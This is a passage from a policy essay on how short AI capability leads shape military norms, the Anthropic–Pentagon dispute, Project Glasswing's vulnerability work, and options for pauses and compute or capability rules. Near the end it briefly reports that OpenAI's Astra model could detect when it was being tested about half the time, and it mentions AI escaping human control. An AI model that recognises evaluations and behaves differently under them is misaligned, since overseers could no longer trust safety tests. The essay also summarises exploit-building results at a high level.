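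A channel like this fits the second view of norms, because a warning is useful to both countries whoever is ahead. But the contest over the lead has limited how much they will cooperate. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation. A short lead may therefore give rivals equal standing without making them more willing to accept limits.

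MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the talks modest for this reason. They want technical experts to compare how they test for risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, without trading concessions, and they would leave out chip controls and open-weight releases. Talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, points to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution.

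Britain wants an agreement among many more countries. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A duty to disclose incidents could support the channel between America and China, although the compact isn't specifically about armed forces.

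The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Burnham would bring together more of the critical states than backed the last REAIM document. Britain can't offer them a lead in AI in return for signing, but it can offer a forum and its AI Security Institute's experience in testing models, which may be enough for an agreement on disclosure. A rule limiting what armed forces can do would probably meet the same opposition as the autonomous weapons talks.

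### Norms carried by technology

China has tried to gain influence by offering other countries AI and help in using it. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the stated aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and lists no rule for armed forces among WAICO's aims.

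WAICO gives followers something they want, as Fang and Zhang say a leader should. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said at the opening conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. But 29 states are only 15% of the UN's members, and joining an organization that offers training is much easier than accepting a limit on weapons.

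Zhang Huibin goes further, predicting that users of China's models will come to accept its standards and rules. Some evidence from technical standards supports this. Fang and Zhang say China had signed more than 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries by 2019, and that it builds its standards into the digital infrastructure it sells. Serbia, which bought Chinese surveillance technology because it was affordable and came with financing, is also a founding member of WAICO, according to the news site Arab48.

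A technical standard determines whether equipment works together, so countries can buy from China without adopting its position on war, and several have. Kenya and Ecuador use equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but both endorsed the 2026 REAIM document that China refused. Pakistan endorsed it too, although it helped found WAICO. Brazil, another founder, was one of seven countries that formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

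Singapore is the clearest counterexample. It builds its national model on Alibaba's Qwen and uses Chinese surveillance systems, but its AI guidelines are close to principles the United States helped write at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It also endorsed the REAIM document. Fang and Zhang call this hedging. Open-weight models make it easier, since withdrawing Qwen would not affect the copies Singapore has already downloaded.

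Good technology doesn't guarantee followers either. Many Western countries restricted or banned Huawei's 5G network equipment, even though it was advanced and cheap, because they worried about Chinese surveillance and went along with an American campaign against the company. Fang and Zhang cite this to show that security and alliances can outweigh a better product. An army choosing AI for its weapons would probably care about security even more than a phone company does.

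### One company's limits on an army

A company can also try to set norms by refusing to allow certain military uses of its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic then asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose.

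The talks broke down, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

Two courts ruled differently on the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one unlawful and said the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label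 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic is considering a further appeal, and Judge Lin's ruling is still in effect.

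Other suppliers were ready to take Anthropic's place. Google, Meta and OpenAI had already dropped their bans on military use, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within days of the break. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If it works as he described, some of Anthropic's limits still apply under a different supplier. But OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to use its models for all lawful purposes, so the agreement may not restrict much that the law allows.

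Short leads weakened Anthropic's position. A buyer that can switch to a model only a few months behind gives up little by refusing a supplier's conditions. If Claude had been two years ahead of every other model, the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to compromise. Switching still takes time, though. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the start of the war on Iran, which began the day after the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

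The lead doesn't explain why the dispute became so bitter, though. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else without designating Anthropic a risk. Judge Lin's finding suggests that the government also wanted to punish a critic. If so, politics explains the blacklisting better than competition between models does.

If all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would find those limits harder to avoid, but it could still download an open-weight model and run it without asking anyone. A law on how the armed forces may use AI would apply to that model too. The law would stay in force when a different company took the lead, although a later government could change it.

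## What a lead of a few months can be used for

Legislatures rarely pass a law in the few months that an AI lead now lasts. The leader can still use that time, for example, to help others prepare for what its models can do, or to slow down and make them safer. Governments can also write rules meant to last after others catch up, but a fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year.

### Preparing for a capability before it spreads

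The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a dangerous AI capability scarce for long, because it gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She compares this to a world in which a small nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI that could help terrorists engineer smallpox would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

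A lead of a few months still gives governments what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could teach power and water companies about the attacks to expect, build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as sketches, not expert recommendations.

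Developers can give defenders more time by delaying the spread of a capability, for example by keeping a new model private, and testers can do so by spotting the capability earlier. If followers take six months to catch up and testers see the capability coming three months before it arrives, defenders have nine months.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defensive measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend against others by training staff and letting very few of them open the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents on its servers. These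 measures work whichever model the criminal used, so they keep working after the leader loses its lead.

Toner admits the window may be too short. Infrastructure companies may be very slow to change, and someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of danger.

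### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders such a window in 2026. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software and in open-source software, while everyone else had to wait. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some had already been using the model for several weeks.

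Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures for those projects show where the work slowed down.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
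| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The number reported includes 175 flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without checking them, because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

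In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but British and American government tests contradict him. His complaint about patches was fair in May, though Anthropic had already said that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before disclosure had only just begun.

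Later evidence is more encouraging, at least for large companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had previously searched only the code of companies with access reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The program may therefore have also helped some companies that never had access to the model.

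Mosk also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the share fell because more flaws were disclosed, which can happen even if defenders don't prevent any attacks. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they reduced attacks.

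The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison, because they follow different disclosure rules and use weaker AI. According to a social media post in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, disclosures rose about 120% relative to the Chinese firms but only about 40% relative to 26 large firms elsewhere.

### How long the window lasted

OpenAI, another closed developer, caught up or nearly did within the month. AISI ranks the gains in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model, made in April among the largest it has seen, though Mythos Preview was still better at building exploits. GPT-5.5 was less of a threat to defenders than an equally good open-weight model would have been, because OpenAI could block dangerous requests.

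In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3 was well short of that level in July. If the unnamed American developer cited by the House committees was right about Z.ai's newest model, that open-weight model was building exploits at a level comparable to Mythos by September, five months after Glasswing launched.

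By November, open-weight models were close to some restricted ones at hacking. Mediafax reports that the testing company Vals had several models try to break into simulated company networks. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

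Finding flaws early protects users only if the patches reach them in time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backward from patches that hadn't yet reached users. Attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so fixing more flaws can put people who update slowly in more danger. Mosk measured how fast companies produced patches, but not how fast their customers installed them.

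People did misuse open models after the restricted release. The clearest case is the attacks with a DeepSeek model that CrowdStrike reported in October, but Ding and Anderson, who relay the report, don't say whether the hackers needed skills close to Mythos Preview's.

Some people called the month "Black October" because researchers disclosed so many critical flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, although he thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working. Open weights weren't responsible for all of the flaws found. The Next Web reports that researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. By 26 October nobody had reported mass attacks through those flaws, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell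 exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The window therefore seems to have been long enough for a large software company to search its own code, but too short for many volunteers to fix theirs or for every user to install the patches. Companies in China and Russia got no window, though they benefit from patches to the American software they use.

### Slowing down

Anthropic can also use its lead to pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants to use the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions). He called six weeks "substantial"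 because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median of two to three days. That is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the model's weights harder to steal, because a theft could erase Anthropic's whole lead.

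A simple calculation shows the most that a pause can achieve. Suppose developer i would reach a dangerous capability at time Tᵢ but pauses for dᵢ months. The world first sees the capability at

the smallest value of Tᵢ + dᵢ.

If only the leader pauses, the delay lasts as long as the pause or the leader's lead over the next developer, whichever is shorter, because the next developer gets there anyway once it has made up that lead. If several developers pause together, the lead that counts is the one over the first developer outside the group.

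Imagine that the leader is one month ahead of an American rival, seven months ahead of a Chinese developer and 18 months ahead of anyone else.

| Who pauses for a year | Who reaches the capability first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | The American rival | 1 month |
| All the American developers | The Chinese developer | 7 months |
| The American and Chinese developers | The original leader | 12 months |

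According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Based on Amodei's estimate of the lead over China, the American companies could gain at most about a year by pausing together if Chinese developers carried on at the same pace.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American models, methods and training data so closely. The article concludes that limits on American companies' compute or automated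 research would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it.

This is a good reason to think that a pause by all the American companies could last longer than the measured lag suggests. It applies much less to a pause by only one of them. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google could keep going, because they have plenty of chips and find many new methods themselves.

ChinaTalk also considers holding finished models back for longer. If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. The delay wouldn't slow research inside the American companies, but it could lengthen the preparation window if defenders got access to the models first, as they did with Mythos Preview.

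### Getting rivals to slow down together

Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to be the first to slow down, even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer. A company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers within weeks. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

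Amodei replies that companies copy good practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this but points out that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence, and that a company in second place could set the same example.

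Rivals also need to know that a pause is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Amodei wants every frontier company to accept outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and they could check both dates. In October, he said Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through an earlier delay, when it kept Mythos back from February to June.

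Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, so a wait that long would probably leave its researchers working with a model one or two generations old. The company would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, which is exempt, but much of the work could count as either.

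OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the day Amodei announced the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Since the limits would apply to every company that agreed, the leader wouldn't have to give up its lead to respect them.

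The companies would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. By the formula in *Meek Models*, raising training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers perplexity from about 6.05 to 5.87, a change of only 3%. Companies would have to agree on very fine distinctions, and on which text to use.

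Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised stronger objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making it better at predicting text. Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. A limit based on an imperfect measure could still work if the companies checked that measure against several others, but they would find it harder to agree on who had crossed the limit.

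Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has proposed that the company with the best model stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access (quoted in Willison, 2026). Applying this rule requires only a ranking of the models. It would reduce the leader's power, but others could use the model to overtake the leader, so the frontier would still advance. Giving everyone access to a model like Mythos Preview would also end the preparation window on the day of release. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, and offered the idea as a challenge to companies that say they do.

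The longest pause would need China's cooperation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China stop frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because it requires leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, suggest a more modest start, with the US government taking cheap steps now so that it could slow AI research later if it had to. That seems sensible, because a government with only months to act after it sees a danger would otherwise spend them working out how to verify a pause.

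### Why a compute limit wears out

Laws could make everyone slow down or take precautions at a fixed threshold. The withdrawn American licensing rule and the Chinese draft both used 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as the threshold. Officials can estimate compute before training starts, and few companies can afford that much. But the efficiency gains that make a capability cheaper also reduce the compute it needs. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 10²⁵ after 2.1 years.

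| Years after the capability first appears | FLOP needed if efficiency triples each year | FLOP needed if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A developer that never used more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest Chinese training run as of October, would get the capability without crossing the limit, after 18 months at the slower rate or about eight months at the faster one. Distillation could get it there sooner, unless the rule also counted the compute used to train the teacher model.

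A fixed compute limit would cover more companies over time. If the largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP today and that amount grows 4.1-fold a year, it will be 19 times as large in 2.1 years. A company with a nineteenth of the leader's compute would then have to comply. But another company could by then build the original dangerous capability with a tenth of the limit, so the rule wouldn't apply to it.

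### Rules that update, and rules on capability or use

Lawmakers could change the limit every year. If they wanted it to keep covering the same capability, they would have to cut it to a third of its previous level each time. After a little over five years it would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 took to train. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organizations had already trained models with more compute than that by 2024, and they think such a rule would eventually apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

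Alternatively, the limit could rise with the frontier, so that it always covered only the few largest developers. Bernardi and colleagues think this kind of rule is more likely to remain workable. Toner thinks export controls on chips make sense for the same purpose, because they can reduce the number of companies able to build enormous clusters, though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. A rising limit would suit rules about automated research or new dangers, which the largest developers will probably meet first. But it wouldn't cover smaller developers who later reproduced an older capability, such as Mythos Preview's.

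A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without better safety and security. Cheaper training wouldn't weaken this rule, but someone would have to test the models, and the tests are getting less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect a test about half the time, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers couldn't say whether it was safe. Zvi also worries that a determined company could game a mandatory risk report.

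Tests before release also don't cover the changes that users later make to open-weight models. Rules on a capability are therefore most useful during the preparation window, before many developers have it.

Rules on use don't depend on how a model was built. Laws against breaking into a hospital's computers apply whether the attacker used Mythos, a copy of DeepSeek or no AI at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. It treats that burden as a reason to be wary of such extraordinary measures for AI.

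But punishment comes after the harm, and a terrorist who expects to die may not fear it. To prevent attacks that could kill thousands of people, governments would also have to control the materials or services an attacker needs. DNA suppliers can screen an order for smallpox genes no matter which AI model the customer used to plan it. Armed forces are harder to control this way, because governments would have to enforce the rules on themselves, and several of the most powerful governments still oppose binding limits on autonomous weapons.
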